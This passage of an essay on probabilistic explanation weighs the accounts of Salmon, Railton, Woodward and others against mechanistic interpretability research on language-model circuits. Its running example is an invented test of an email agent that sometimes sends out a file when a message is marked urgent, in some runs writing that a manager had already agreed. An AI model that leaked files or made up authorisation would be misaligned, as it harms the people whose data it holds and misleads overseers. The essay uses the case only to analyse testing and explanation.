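| Without the urgent line | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |

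The last two rows show that the icon makes no difference to the rate of sending once we know whether the run was urgent. In the first row, the rate is nearly twice as high with the icon only because 27% of the runs with the icon are urgent, compared with 11% of those without it.

Salmon's term for this, which he took from his teacher Hans Reichenbach, is "screening off". A factor D screens off another factor C from an outcome B, within a class A, if

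$$P(B \mid A, C, D) = P(B \mid A, D) \neq P(B \mid A, C)$$

In the example, D is the urgent line and C is the icon. The chance of sending is 12% in urgent runs with the icon and 12% in all urgent runs, but 3.8% in all runs with the icon, so the urgent line screens off the icon. The icon doesn't screen off the urgent line, because among runs with the icon, the urgent line still raises the rate from 0.75% to 12%. Salmon's rule requires replacing a screened-off factor with the factor that screens it off, so the icon drops out and the list goes back to two cells.

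Salmon applied the same rule to the barometer that falls before a storm. On days when air pressure has dropped across the whole area, a storm is equally likely whether or not the barometer in the house has fallen. But when the barometer has fallen, the chance of a storm still depends on whether the pressure has really dropped, because the instrument could be faulty or someone could be playing a joke. The drop in pressure therefore screens off the barometer from the storm. Neither Hempel's criterion of high probability nor Mellor's criterion of raised probability could exclude the barometer, but Salmon's rule excluded it without using the idea of a cause.

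Real data would be less tidy than the invented table. If there had been one more sending in the 50 urgent runs without the icon, that rate would have been 14% instead of 12%, and the testers would have had to judge whether the icon mattered after all or the difference was due to chance.

### Different causes, same probabilities

The main objection to Salmon's model is that probabilities don't determine what causes what. In the example, the urgent line makes the icon more common and also makes the agent more likely to send the file. Suppose instead that the email program had flagged messages first, and the testers had then added the urgent line more often to flagged messages. The table could have been the same, and the urgent line would still have screened off the icon. But the icon would now be a cause of sending, because it would lead to the urgent line, which leads to sending.

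The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the agent's behavior. If the urgent line leads to the icon, removing every icon leaves the rate of sending at 3%. If the icon leads to the urgent line, then with every icon removed, the testers add the line to only 11% of the messages, and the rate falls to 2%. Salmon's list is the same in both cases. The testers in the original example can tell the cases apart only because they chose the urgent runs at random, so the icon can't have influenced the choice. The probabilities don't include this fact about how they ran the test.

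The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the barometer. If falling barometers lowered the air pressure, and low pressure brought storms, we would observe the same relevance relations as we do now. With more factors, many more causal arrangements can fit the same probabilities. Researchers who study a network by finding correlations inside it face the same difficulty, for instance when they use probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a property in the network's internal activity).

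Salmon's 1971 essay already contained a sign of trouble for his account. The two leading actors in a play eat the same spoiled food, both fall ill, and the theater cancels the performance. Salmon wanted the food to screen off the cancellation, so that the food would explain the illness and the cancellation wouldn't. But ordinary records wouldn't show this. Spoiled food doesn't always make people ill, so even if we know the actors ate it, learning that the theater canceled the show makes their illness more likely. Salmon got the result he wanted by imagining an experiment in which the theater keeps healthy substitutes ready, or cancels shows when nobody is ill. The cancellation then carries no information about the actors' health. Separating cause from effect took an intervention on the theater, because the recorded frequencies weren't enough. Salmon admitted at the end of the essay that he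 would have "serious misgivings" about his account if nobody could analyze causation in statistical terms.

He later gave up the attempt. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) argued that a correlation itself needs explaining. Sailors knew long before Newton that the tides follow the position and phase of the moon, but they rightly thought they didn't understand why. Newton's theory of gravity supplied the missing connection.

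Salmon came to treat relevance as the first of two steps in an explanation. His example was leukemia among soldiers who had watched an atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. A soldier's chance of getting the disease was well under 1%, but it was much higher than other people's, so being near the explosion was relevant. The second step was to trace how the explosion led to the disease. Nuclear reactions in the bomb released radiation, which traveled to the soldier, and cells in his body absorbed it and became more susceptible to leukemia. Salmon called the traveling radiation a causal process, and its release and absorption causal interactions, even though each interaction could be a matter of chance.

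Salmon distinguished causal processes from mere sequences of events by asking whether a change made at one point would persist. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies through the air, so its flight is a causal process. If someone distorts a moving shadow by holding a hand in the light, the shadow returns to its old shape as soon as the hand is gone, so its movement isn't a causal process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, Salmon's mature view was that explaining something means showing the causal mechanisms responsible for it.

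This answers the objection about the barometer, since no process runs from the needle to the storm. The icon is a harder case. If it is part of the prompt, the network processes it with the rest of the prompt, so there is a path from the icon to the output even if the icon has no effect on whether the agent sends the file. To explain why the agent sends the file, the testers would have to trace the paths through the network and also find out which of them change the probability of sending it.

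## Explaining by the mechanism behind the probabilities

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, held that we explain a chance event by describing the mechanism that gave it its probability, however small that probability was.

Railton agreed that a falling barometer doesn't explain bad weather. He thought a drop in air pressure doesn't explain it well either, if that is all we know. The drop in pressure is a real cause, and people who could control the pressure could control the weather. But they would know only that this method works reliably until they learned how low pressure produces a storm.

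### One uranium nucleus

Railton's main example is a single uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons bound together) during some short interval. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the event is extremely improbable. He explains it in four steps:

1. Derive a law from a theory of the mechanism. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, while the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. In classical physics, the particle could never get out. In quantum mechanics, it has a small chance of turning up on the other side, which physicists call tunneling. Solving the equations for uranium-238 gives the rate of escape, λ. The resulting law is that every uranium-238 nucleus has the same probability of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length $t$, unless outside radiation disturbs it:

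$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

2. State the facts of the case. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no radiation disturbed it.
3. Deduce that this nucleus had probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of emitting an alpha particle in the interval.
4. Add that it did emit one.

Like Hempel's explanation of the jar lid, the argument in steps 1 to 3 is strictly deductive. But it proves only that the nucleus had a specific, tiny probability of decaying. Railton called step 4 a "parenthetic addendum" because it does not follow from the first three. Without the addendum, he wrote, we have explained why the nucleus had that probability, but not why it decayed.

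The addendum also lets us chain explanations. Once we have added that the nucleus decayed, we can use the decay to explain a mark on a nearby photographic plate. Similarly, in the file-sending example, the agent had a 10% chance in an urgent run of writing that the manager had already agreed. If we add that it did write this, we could use that fact to help derive the 90% chance of sending the file. The derivation would have to show that the written sentence affects what the network does next.

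Hempel required the event to be highly probable because he wanted to infer the event itself. Railton infers only the event's probability, and that inference is just as strict for a tiny probability as for a large one. He imagines a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped at any particular red stop, although it can't stop on red without stopping at one of them. The same problem arises for language models, because an agent can't decline a request without writing some exact text, and every long text is extremely improbable.

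Railton conceded that his explanation doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. In his view, asking for a further reason why the nucleus decayed is asking for "chances without chance."

Railton's account also doesn't depend on what we happen to know. Suppose 99% of people with mononucleosis get swollen glands, and Jones has the disease. We then learn that he had it once before without swelling, and that people with that history have a 90% chance of avoiding swelling again. Under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, we must use the narrowest relevant class we know of, so what counts as the explanation changes with our knowledge.

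Railton required only that the law be true. If physicists discovered two types of uranium-238 nuclei with different decay rates, the single law for all of them would turn out to have always been false. It would have correctly predicted how much of a large sample decays, but it would never have explained a decay. The 3% figure in the file-sending example fails in the same way. It gives the right total for the 1,000 runs, but no run, urgent or not, had a 3% chance of sending the file when the agent started.

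Railton meant his account only for processes that are genuinely indeterministic, which sampling with a pseudo-random number generator may not be.

### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Mechanistic interpretability researchers similarly try to find the process inside a network that gives an output its probability. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task. *MechRL* (2026), for example, searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and grades each one by how closely its next-token probabilities match those of the whole network.

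Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the neural network but not the rest of the system, such as the sampling method and any tools. It can therefore show why each possible next token had its probability, but not why the software drew one token rather than another. It corresponds to Railton's explanation without the addendum.

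An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone who says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation gives a cause for every step, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces every step from cause to effect. "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but no mechanism. The mechanism is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them.

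A *falsifiable* explanation makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

Unlike Railton's account, this definition doesn't require a general law. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that relying on general laws makes an explanation better, and they rate circuit research poorly on this criterion. Researchers who find a circuit in one network usually have no law that predicts which other networks will contain it.

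Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioral faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model, layer by layer. Suppose one calculator multiplies by looking up answers in a table and another by repeated addition. A description of repeated addition is behaviorally faithful to both calculators, but explanatorily faithful only to the second.

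Researchers can easily mistake an explanation that fits a model's behavior for one that identifies its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that published seemingly valid explanations of how the same model performs the same algorithmic task, but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Better tests of behavior don't necessarily settle such disputes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) checks whether a circuit gives the same answers as the full model on new prompts, but acknowledges that different circuits could pass.

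Railton would also want more than matching outputs. He said that if an explanation has the right law but a mistaken theory of the mechanism, it is less satisfactory the worse the mistake is, though he didn't get more specific than that.

### A derivation that nobody understands

The main difficulty for this approach is that every ordinary run of a network already derives the exact probability of the next token. In the refund example, simple arithmetic led from the customer's request to a 64% chance of looking up the order. A real network's derivation has billions of steps, but each is just as simple.

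Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the complete record of these steps the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It meets all four of their conditions. It is also perfectly faithful in both senses, because its intermediate steps are the same as the network's.

We seem to meet Railton's demand too. "Any network with these weights gives this prompt a 64% chance of continuing this way" is a universal statement, and it follows from the mathematics of the network. Together with the weights, the prompt and the token the software drew, this gives us all four of Railton's steps. Yet someone could check every multiplication without learning why the model is more likely to look up the order than to deny the refund. To learn that, they would need to know what the numbers inside the network stand for.

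Railton could deny that the statement about the network is a law. He held that a law must follow from theory without particular facts, and the weights of one network are particular facts. But circuits depend on those weights too, so this answer would also disqualify most of mechanistic interpretability.

The difficulty is less severe for kinds of output, such as sending the file. The weights still determine the 12% chance, but nobody could fully derive it from them. Testers have to estimate it by sampling or, for very rare outputs, perhaps from the network's structure.

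For single tokens, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the full record is a valid explanation but deny that it is a good one. It is as complicated as the network, it yields no new predictions, and it treats every input separately.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the view that only an account of a model's individual multiplications is completely true and that every other account is a simplification. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and the mechanisms of cells are no less real because they consist of molecules. By the same reasoning, a circuit can be as real as the multiplications that make it up.

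Mechanists still need to say what a circuit adds to the full record. They can say that it compresses the record, generalizes to new prompts, or shows which parts of the network matter.

### Closing quotation marks and brackets

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) provides a good test of these three answers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

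They found the circuits by ablation, fixing the activity of everything outside the circuit at its average value so that it carried no information about the prompt. The remaining parts had to do the task with an average penalty of 0.15, measured by the same logarithmic rule that can score predictors. A model would get that penalty if it always gave the right token a probability of about 86%.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (such as individual neurons) and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.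 This makes the matching mark more likely.

#### Compression

The description of the quotation circuit is much shorter than the full record. It fits in a short paragraph, and the circuit does the task almost perfectly.

Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They favor compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy, but the proof would be enormously long. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of nearly the same accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for much larger models.

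A short explanation may not exist. Gao and colleagues found theirs partly by building networks that were easy to explain. The circuits in these networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. They also warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description." Such a model's probabilities would still have an exact derivation, but it would be long.

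#### Generalization

A stronger reason to prefer a circuit to the full record is that a circuit can generalize, whereas the full record covers only one prompt. Gao and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so there are more than 10³³ possible ten-token prompts, and each would need its own record.

Another task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit detects each opening bracket and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

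This method has a predictable weakness. Suppose a simple list has one opening bracket in ten tokens, for an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two in ten, for an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of only 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as simple.

Gao and colleagues found that the full model, not just the circuit, made this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. They had inferred the weakness on long lists from a sparse network, but ordinary networks of similar ability failed on long lists too.

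Running the model on a long list would have shown that it fails, but the full records for short lists, where it succeeds, wouldn't have given an obvious reason to try a long one. Railton made a similar point about uranium, that the theory behind the probability also shows how to change it.

#### The parts that matter

The full record includes every weight but doesn't show which ones the output depends on most. Gao and colleagues tested this with two kinds of ablation. The circuits could do the tasks when everything else was fixed at its average, and the model did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit. Both tests are necessary because a circuit that can do a task alone may not be the one the intact model depends on, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains. Gao and colleagues add that fixing parts at their average isn't a perfect test, and circuits found by search methods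 can also include parts that do nothing.

Railton's explanation also leaves out whatever makes no difference to the chance of decay, such as the temperature of the laboratory. The same rule would exclude almost nothing from an ordinary network, because nearly every weight can slightly change the exact probability. Researchers get a small circuit only by accepting an approximation.

Gao and colleagues test their circuits on success at the task, not on how well they match the full model's probabilities. After reducing a model to a circuit, they often found that the circuit's probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often it was right. They corrected this by rescaling and shifting the logits, but said it was unclear whether this was justified in general. Rescaling logits has the same effect as changing the temperature, which can alter the probabilities a great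 deal without changing which token is most likely. The circuits are therefore better at explaining which token the model favors than how strongly the model favors it. Railton would consider this a serious flaw, because on his account an explanation that gives the wrong probability is false.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes closer to what Railton wanted, since it tries to explain one particular probability. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a small model gives the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons scores 0.95 for reproducing this, where 1 would be perfect. Removing those neurons leaves a score of 0.2, where 0 would mean that the circuit was responsible for everything. This is one example with an almost certain next word, so it doesn't show that a circuit could account for a probability like 12%.

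### From two tokens to a sent file

Gao and colleagues explain only a small part of what their own sparse models do. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Their description of the bracket circuit omits 59 components with 1,217 connections. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so a company couldn't realistically rebuild its email agent this way.

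The researchers made a first attempt to apply their method to an ordinary network. They trained a sparse model alongside it, along with a way to translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

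In the file-sending example, a mechanist would look for the process that raises the chance of sending from 0.75% to 12% when the prompt includes the urgent line. If the testers found a circuit that detected urgency and made sending more likely, they would know where to intervene, even if their account of the circuit predicted a 20% chance. To satisfy Railton, the account would have to predict 12%. The agent also writes many tokens before it sends anything, so explaining a single run would require a derivation like the one for the quotation mark at every token that affected the result, each followed by an addendum saying which token the software drew.

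## Explaining the probabilities but not the single outcome

Railton derived the chance that a nucleus would decay, then added as a separate remark that it did decay. James Woodward, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that remark is not part of the explanation. In his view, quantum mechanics explains the probability of a decay, but nothing explains why a particular atom decayed when it did.

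He rejects every explanation of the following form, where $p$ may be less than 1:

$$
\begin{array}{l}
\text{Events of kind } K \text{ have probability } p \text{ of occurring.} \\
e \text{ is an event of kind } K. \\
\hline
e \text{ occurs.}
\end{array}
$$

Suppose that all radium atoms have probability $p$ of decaying within a certain time, and that this is a radium atom. These two statements are supposed to explain why the atom decayed within that time. Hempel would have accepted this explanation only for a high $p$, while Salmon thought a low $p$ could explain the decay just as well. Woodward calls such explanations "statistical explanations" and denies that there are any, whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

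### What would have been different

On Woodward's dependence account, explaining something means showing what it depends on. An explanation must therefore show how the explanandum would have been different if an intervention had changed the factors it cites. An intervention is a change that someone or something makes to a factor from outside. A barometer reading doesn't explain the weather, because moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather.

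Woodward's example of a good explanation is tunneling, the process by which the alpha particle escapes in Railton's example. For a barrier of constant height $V$ and width $w$, the chance that a particle of mass $m$ and energy $E$ gets through is approximately

$$P \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{2w}{\hbar}\sqrt{2m(V-E)}\right)$$

where $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. The formula gives the probability and also shows how it would change. Doubling the width squares it, so a chance of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. Making the particle four times as heavy has the same effect. The explanandum here is a probability, and the width, mass and energies are what it depends on.

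The softmax formula gives the same kind of explanation for a language model's next token. In the refund example, it shows how the chance of a denied refund would change with the temperature. Ablation experiments also fit the account well because they are interventions.

Whether the radium atom decayed doesn't depend, in Woodward's sense, on its probability of decaying. Suppose the atom had a 50% chance of decaying and did decay. It might still have decayed if the chance had been 1%, and it might not have if the chance had been 99%, so we can't say that a different probability would have kept it intact. Woodward also doubts that anyone can intervene on a probability. We can change a coin's chance of landing heads by moving its center of mass, but we can't change the chance without changing something else about the coin.

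### Why syphilis explains paresis

Scriven's example of paresis, which only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop, seems to count against this view. Salmon took it to show that a low probability can explain an outcome.

Woodward agrees that the syphilis explains the paresis but denies that the probability is part of the explanation. Untreated syphilis is the only cause of paresis, so Jones, who had both, wouldn't have developed paresis if he hadn't had syphilis. That satisfies the dependence account. The explanation would be just as good if the probability were 0.01 or 0.9, or if nobody knew it.

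Now suppose Smith also has untreated syphilis but never develops paresis, which had a 75% chance of happening. We wouldn't say that Smith escaped paresis because of the syphilis. The accounts differ on the two patients:

| Account | Does syphilis explain Jones's paresis? | Does syphilis explain why Smith has none? |
|---|---|---|
| The probability must be high | No | Yes, if 75% is high enough |
| Any correct probability will do | Yes | Yes |
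| Woodward's dependence account | Yes | No |

Only the last row matches what most people would say. This is probably Woodward's best argument, because it shows that the low probability isn't needed in the standard example of a low-probability explanation.

The same reasoning seems to apply to Salmon's alloy of uranium and lead. If the atom that decayed had been a stable lead atom, it wouldn't have decayed, so the fact that it was uranium helps explain the decay. But the tiny probability of decay plays no part in this explanation.

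Woodward then adds a second possible cause of paresis to the example, one that gives Jones a 10% chance of the disease even without syphilis. Jones has both causes, which together raise the chance to 35%, and he develops paresis. We can no longer say that he wouldn't have developed it without syphilis, because the other cause might have been enough. Woodward concludes that we can't explain Jones's paresis by his syphilis, although the syphilis may still have been responsible.

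Among 1,000 such patients, about 350 would become ill, compared with about 100 if none of them had syphilis. The syphilis accounts for roughly 250 extra cases, but unless we learn more, we can't say it explains any particular case.

It is also unclear whether the explanation fails or we just can't tell whether it succeeds. Woodward says that the claim "without syphilis, no paresis" is false in this case, but his reason is that we can't rule out the other cause given what we know. Ignorance normally leaves a claim uncertain rather than false. A closer examination might show which cause was at work if the disease involves no real chance, but if it does, there may be nothing more to find.

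Woodward argues against saving the explanation by weakening the condition, so that a factor explains an outcome if the outcome *might* not have happened without it. The weaker condition would count irrelevant factors as explanations. Suppose an atom in Los Angeles decays by chance on a day when it is sunny in Shanghai. If it hadn't been sunny in Shanghai, the atom might not have decayed, but only because its decay was a matter of chance whatever the weather.

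### One cause, two opposite outcomes

Salmon discussed a rule he called Principle 1: if circumstances of some type explain an outcome on one occasion, circumstances of the same type can't explain an incompatible outcome on another. He admitted the rule is intuitive but had to reject it, because on his account the same facts can explain opposite outcomes.

Woodward keeps the rule because he thinks a dependence account needs it. If the same circumstances could explain an outcome and its absence equally well, the outcome would not depend on them in any sense. Mellor relied on a similar test, but he used it to argue that an explanation must make its outcome probable. Woodward's version rules out explaining even a probable outcome unless something made the difference between its happening and not happening.

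An anonymous referee suggested a counterexample to Woodward. Suppose people can catch disease Y only after having disease X. X sometimes leads directly to Y and sometimes makes the patient immune to it, so X seems to explain both why some people get Y and why others don't. Woodward answers that X affects Y by two routes, and that we should hold one fixed while we examine the other. Among people who don't become immune, X explains only why they get Y. Similarly, a line in a prompt could make an agent both more helpful and more suspicious, and researchers would have to separate these effects before using the line as an explanation.

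One can agree with Woodward about probabilities and still think that chance outcomes have explanations. Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, argue that the setup of a chance process explains its outcome, while the probability explains why the setup does so. Their example is an atom of bohrium, an element with a half-life of about a minute. If someone isolates a bohrium atom and it decays 30 seconds later, the explanation is that it was an isolated bohrium atom. This explanation is only partial, because nothing explains why the atom didn't last for days.

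Hicks and Wilson avoid treating a probability as a kind of cause, but they give up Principle 1. If the atom did last for days, they would say that the setup explained that too, since it made the long survival possible. To make this more plausible, they say the setup can explain why an unlikely outcome occurred rather than not occurring, but not why it occurred rather than a likelier one. This distinction helps when there are many possible outcomes, such as the numbers on a die, but not with the atom, because if it can only decay or not decay, the two questions are the same.

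### An idle wheel

Woodward's second argument doesn't rely on the dependence account. He says the supposed explanations of single outcomes are an "idle wheel" because scientists never need them to judge a theory.

Suppose first that every correct probability explains its outcome equally well. Then all theories with accurate probabilities explain single outcomes equally well, so we can't choose between them on that basis. We still need ordinary statistical tests to find out which probabilities are accurate.

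Woodward finds it pointless to compare how well a theory explains more and less probable outcomes, since all that matters is whether the probabilities are right. Quantum mechanics might correctly give a particle a 50% chance of crossing one barrier and an 80% chance of crossing another. If high probabilities explained better, it would explain the second crossing better than the first, although it derives both probabilities in the same way. A preference for high probabilities could also mislead us. If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, a 90% chance of heads would make each of the six heads more probable than a 50% chance would, but that's no reason to think the coin is biased.

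Woodward gives the same answer to Strevens and Clatterbuck, who drew opposite conclusions from the theories that scientists accepted. He points out that explaining a fact is different from being supported by it. General relativity explains why dropped objects fall, but their falling doesn't favor it over Newton's theory, which also explains why they fall. Conversely, a count of heads can be evidence for a coin's bias even if the bias doesn't explain the count.

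The argument counts against inferring from scientists' choices of theory that single chance outcomes must have explanations, but it doesn't show that such outcomes have none. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that finding explanations is a goal of science in its own right and not a way of finding out which theories are true. If so, an explanation of a single outcome could be worth having even if it never helped anyone choose a theory. Testers who read the log of a leaked file want to know why the agent leaked it, and mostly aren't choosing between theories.

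### Silver atoms and ice cubes

Many philosophers who doubt that a probability explains a single event still think it explains a pattern of events. In *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, Emery (2012) defines chance, or objective probability, as probability that explains how often something happens.

Emery compares two patterns. The first is that a neighborhood cat is usually under the porch when it rains. The cat's dislike of getting wet explains this pattern, while the high probability that it will be there on a rainy day does not. The second is that when a physicist sends silver atoms through magnets that deflect each atom up or down, most go up. If quantum mechanics is indeterministic, the atoms that go up have no hidden feature that the others lack, and we can say only that each atom was very likely to go up. Emery argues that this probability must explain why most of them did,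 because nothing else could, and a pattern that holds in experiment after experiment can't be left as a coincidence.

On Woodward's account, quantum mechanics can still explain the probabilities. The experimenter has already passed the atoms through one set of magnets and kept only those that went up. If the second set is at an angle $\theta$ to the first, each atom's chance of going up again is $\cos^2(\theta/2)$, which is about 93% at 30 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. The angle explains this chance, but Woodward denies that the chance explains the proportion of atoms that go up. He argues that if making a proportion probable were enough to explain it, making a single event equally probable should be enough to explain that event.

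This is a problem for Emery, who says it is extremely important to explain why most atoms go up but not why one particular atom did. The pattern is more likely than the single deflection, but both are very likely, so Emery would need to explain why this difference of degree matters so much.

Woodward adds that someone who explains proportions by their high probability must also decide which range of proportions to explain. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of between 2 and 18 heads is about 99.996%, and the chance of between 6 and 14 is about 96%. Any probability of heads makes some range likely, so it's easy to find a range that the coin's fairness seems to explain.

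The most common complaint about Woodward's view is that we can explain why an ice cube melts in warm water. According to statistical mechanics, the molecules could move so that the ice grows and the water around it boils, but this is so improbable that nobody ever sees it. Woodward accepts that the theory explains why a particular ice cube was almost certain to melt, but he denies that this near-certainty explains why it melted. If someone is puzzled that ice melts, he says, it doesn't help them to hear that nearly all ice cubes in warm water do the same.

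A defender of statistical explanation can say that the high probability explains why the ice cube melted, and that statistical mechanics explains why the probability was high. Woodward replies that this doesn't fit how scientists work, though he doesn't have room for a full answer. Emery disagrees, saying that scientists often talk as though the high probability explains why the ice melted on a particular occasion.

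Woodward could make his position easier to accept by analyzing the warm water example the way he analyzes the syphilis example. If the water had been well below freezing, the ice wouldn't have melted, so the warm water explains the melting, whatever its exact probability.

The difficulty is how strictly to take "wouldn't". If statistical mechanics is right, almost anything has some tiny chance of happening. Emery mentions a champagne glass that falls from the Empire State Building and floats gently to the ground because the air molecules happen to line up beneath it. Some philosophers have therefore argued that most ordinary claims about what would have happened are, strictly speaking, untrue. If Woodward requires certainty, he rules out almost every explanation of an everyday event, but if he accepts "almost certainly wouldn't", he has to say how close to certain is enough. Hempel faced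 the same question about high probabilities and thought any exact answer would be arbitrary.

### The urgent line

On Woodward's account, the urgent line clearly explains the difference in rates in the file-sending example, since the testers inserted it at random.

Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, gives a definition that fits this case. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $X$ a condition that someone could change, and let $\mu_x$ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes if $X$ were set to $x$. The distribution of $Y$ depends on $X$ if there are two settings for which

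$$\mu_{x_1} \neq \mu_{x_2}$$

The urgent line raises the probability of sending from 0.75% to 12%. One of Zhang's examples is the effect of minimum wages on the spread of wages across an economy, which economists can explain without explaining what any particular worker earns.

The definition compares what would happen under each setting, rather than what happened in the observed groups. For example, the agent sent the file more often in runs with the flag icon, but only because more of those runs were urgent. Adding or removing the icon wouldn't change the chance of sending.

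Zhang adds that a difference is worth citing in an explanation only if it holds across the conditions the question is about. The testers used one scenario, so they can explain the higher rate only in that scenario. To say that urgency makes the agent leak files in general, they would need to try other files, senders and requests. A good account of the circuit that responds to urgency could also predict how the chance of a leak would change if the message were only slightly urgent.

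In any one of the 24 urgent runs in which the agent sent the file, it would still have had a 0.75% chance of sending it without the urgent line. The testers therefore can't say that the agent wouldn't have sent the file without the line. The same problem arises in the paresis example with a second possible cause, though the numbers here are smaller. By Woodward's standard, the line explains why sending was more likely in that run but not why the agent sent the file.

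Many testers will find this too strict. In 200 runs without the urgent line, they would expect only one or two sendings instead of 24, so they may conclude that the line was responsible for most of the 24. This conclusion assumes there is a fact about what each run would have produced without the line, which depends on how we treat the random draw.

Woodward's standard does allow some explanations of single runs. In all 1,000 runs, a message asked the agent for a copy of the file. If the agent would never have sent the file without being asked, the request explains each of the 30 times it did, just as syphilis explains each case of paresis. But this is hardly what the testers wanted to know, since the agent received the same request in the 970 runs in which it didn't send the file.

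#### If the 0.75% were zero

Suppose the agent never sent the file without the urgent line. The line would then be necessary for sending the file, as syphilis is for paresis. The testers could explain each of the 24 urgent runs in which the agent sent the file by saying that it wouldn't have done so without the line. This explanation wouldn't use the 12% rate. The line still wouldn't explain why the agent didn't send the file in the other 176 urgent runs.

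Some researchers would prefer to explain the rate even in this case. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) considers an event that happens only when a factor is present and a much rarer random condition also holds. Whenever the event happens, it wouldn't have happened without the factor. But in almost all cases the factor makes no difference, because the random condition doesn't hold. The paper therefore explains events by how interventions change their probabilities, because such explanations are easier to test and apply to more than a few cases. Removing the urgent line would likewise make no difference in most urgent runs, because the agent doesn't send the file in those runs anyway.

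The testers would also find it hard to show that the chance was really zero. If the true rate without the line were 0.37%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no sendings in 800 runs.

Language models provide a further reason to doubt it. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling the agent always has some chance of writing the command that sends the file, with or without the urgent line. If the software cuts off improbable tokens before each draw, the chance without the line can be exactly zero. So on a strict reading of Woodward's condition, the urgent line could explain a single sending when the cutoff is on but not when it is off, even if turning it off only raised the chance of sending without the line from zero to one in a billion. That difference seems too small to decide whether the testers have explained why the agent sent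 the file.

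## Letting the standard depend on the question asked

Some philosophers would reply to Woodward that why the agent sends the file more often with the urgent line is a different question from why it sent the file in one particular run. In their view, the answers don't have to meet the same standard.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can ask different questions, so he identifies a question by its topic, its contrast class and its relevance relation. The topic is the fact someone asks about, and the contrast class contains that fact and the alternatives the person has in mind. Eve's offer of an apple can explain why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but we need his motives to explain why he ate it rather than refusing it.

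The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Van Fraassen tells a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a terrace. The tower's owner explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower. A maid says that the owner once killed a woman he loved, and had vowed that the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. He built the tower high enough to keep that vow, so on her account the shadow explains the height. The owner gave a physical cause and the maid gave a motive, and each answer suits a different question.

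A similar choice comes up with language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes studying them at three levels that cognitive scientists use for minds: the function that shaped the system, the solution it found, and the weights and units that implement it. Suppose someone asks why a model ended a Python string with a double quotation mark. We could say that training rewarded the model for predicting code, in which opening and closing marks match. We could also say that the model copies the type of the opening mark, or name the neurons and attention head that do the copying. All three answers can be true, but only the last identifies which part of the network an engineer would need to edit.

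### How good an answer is

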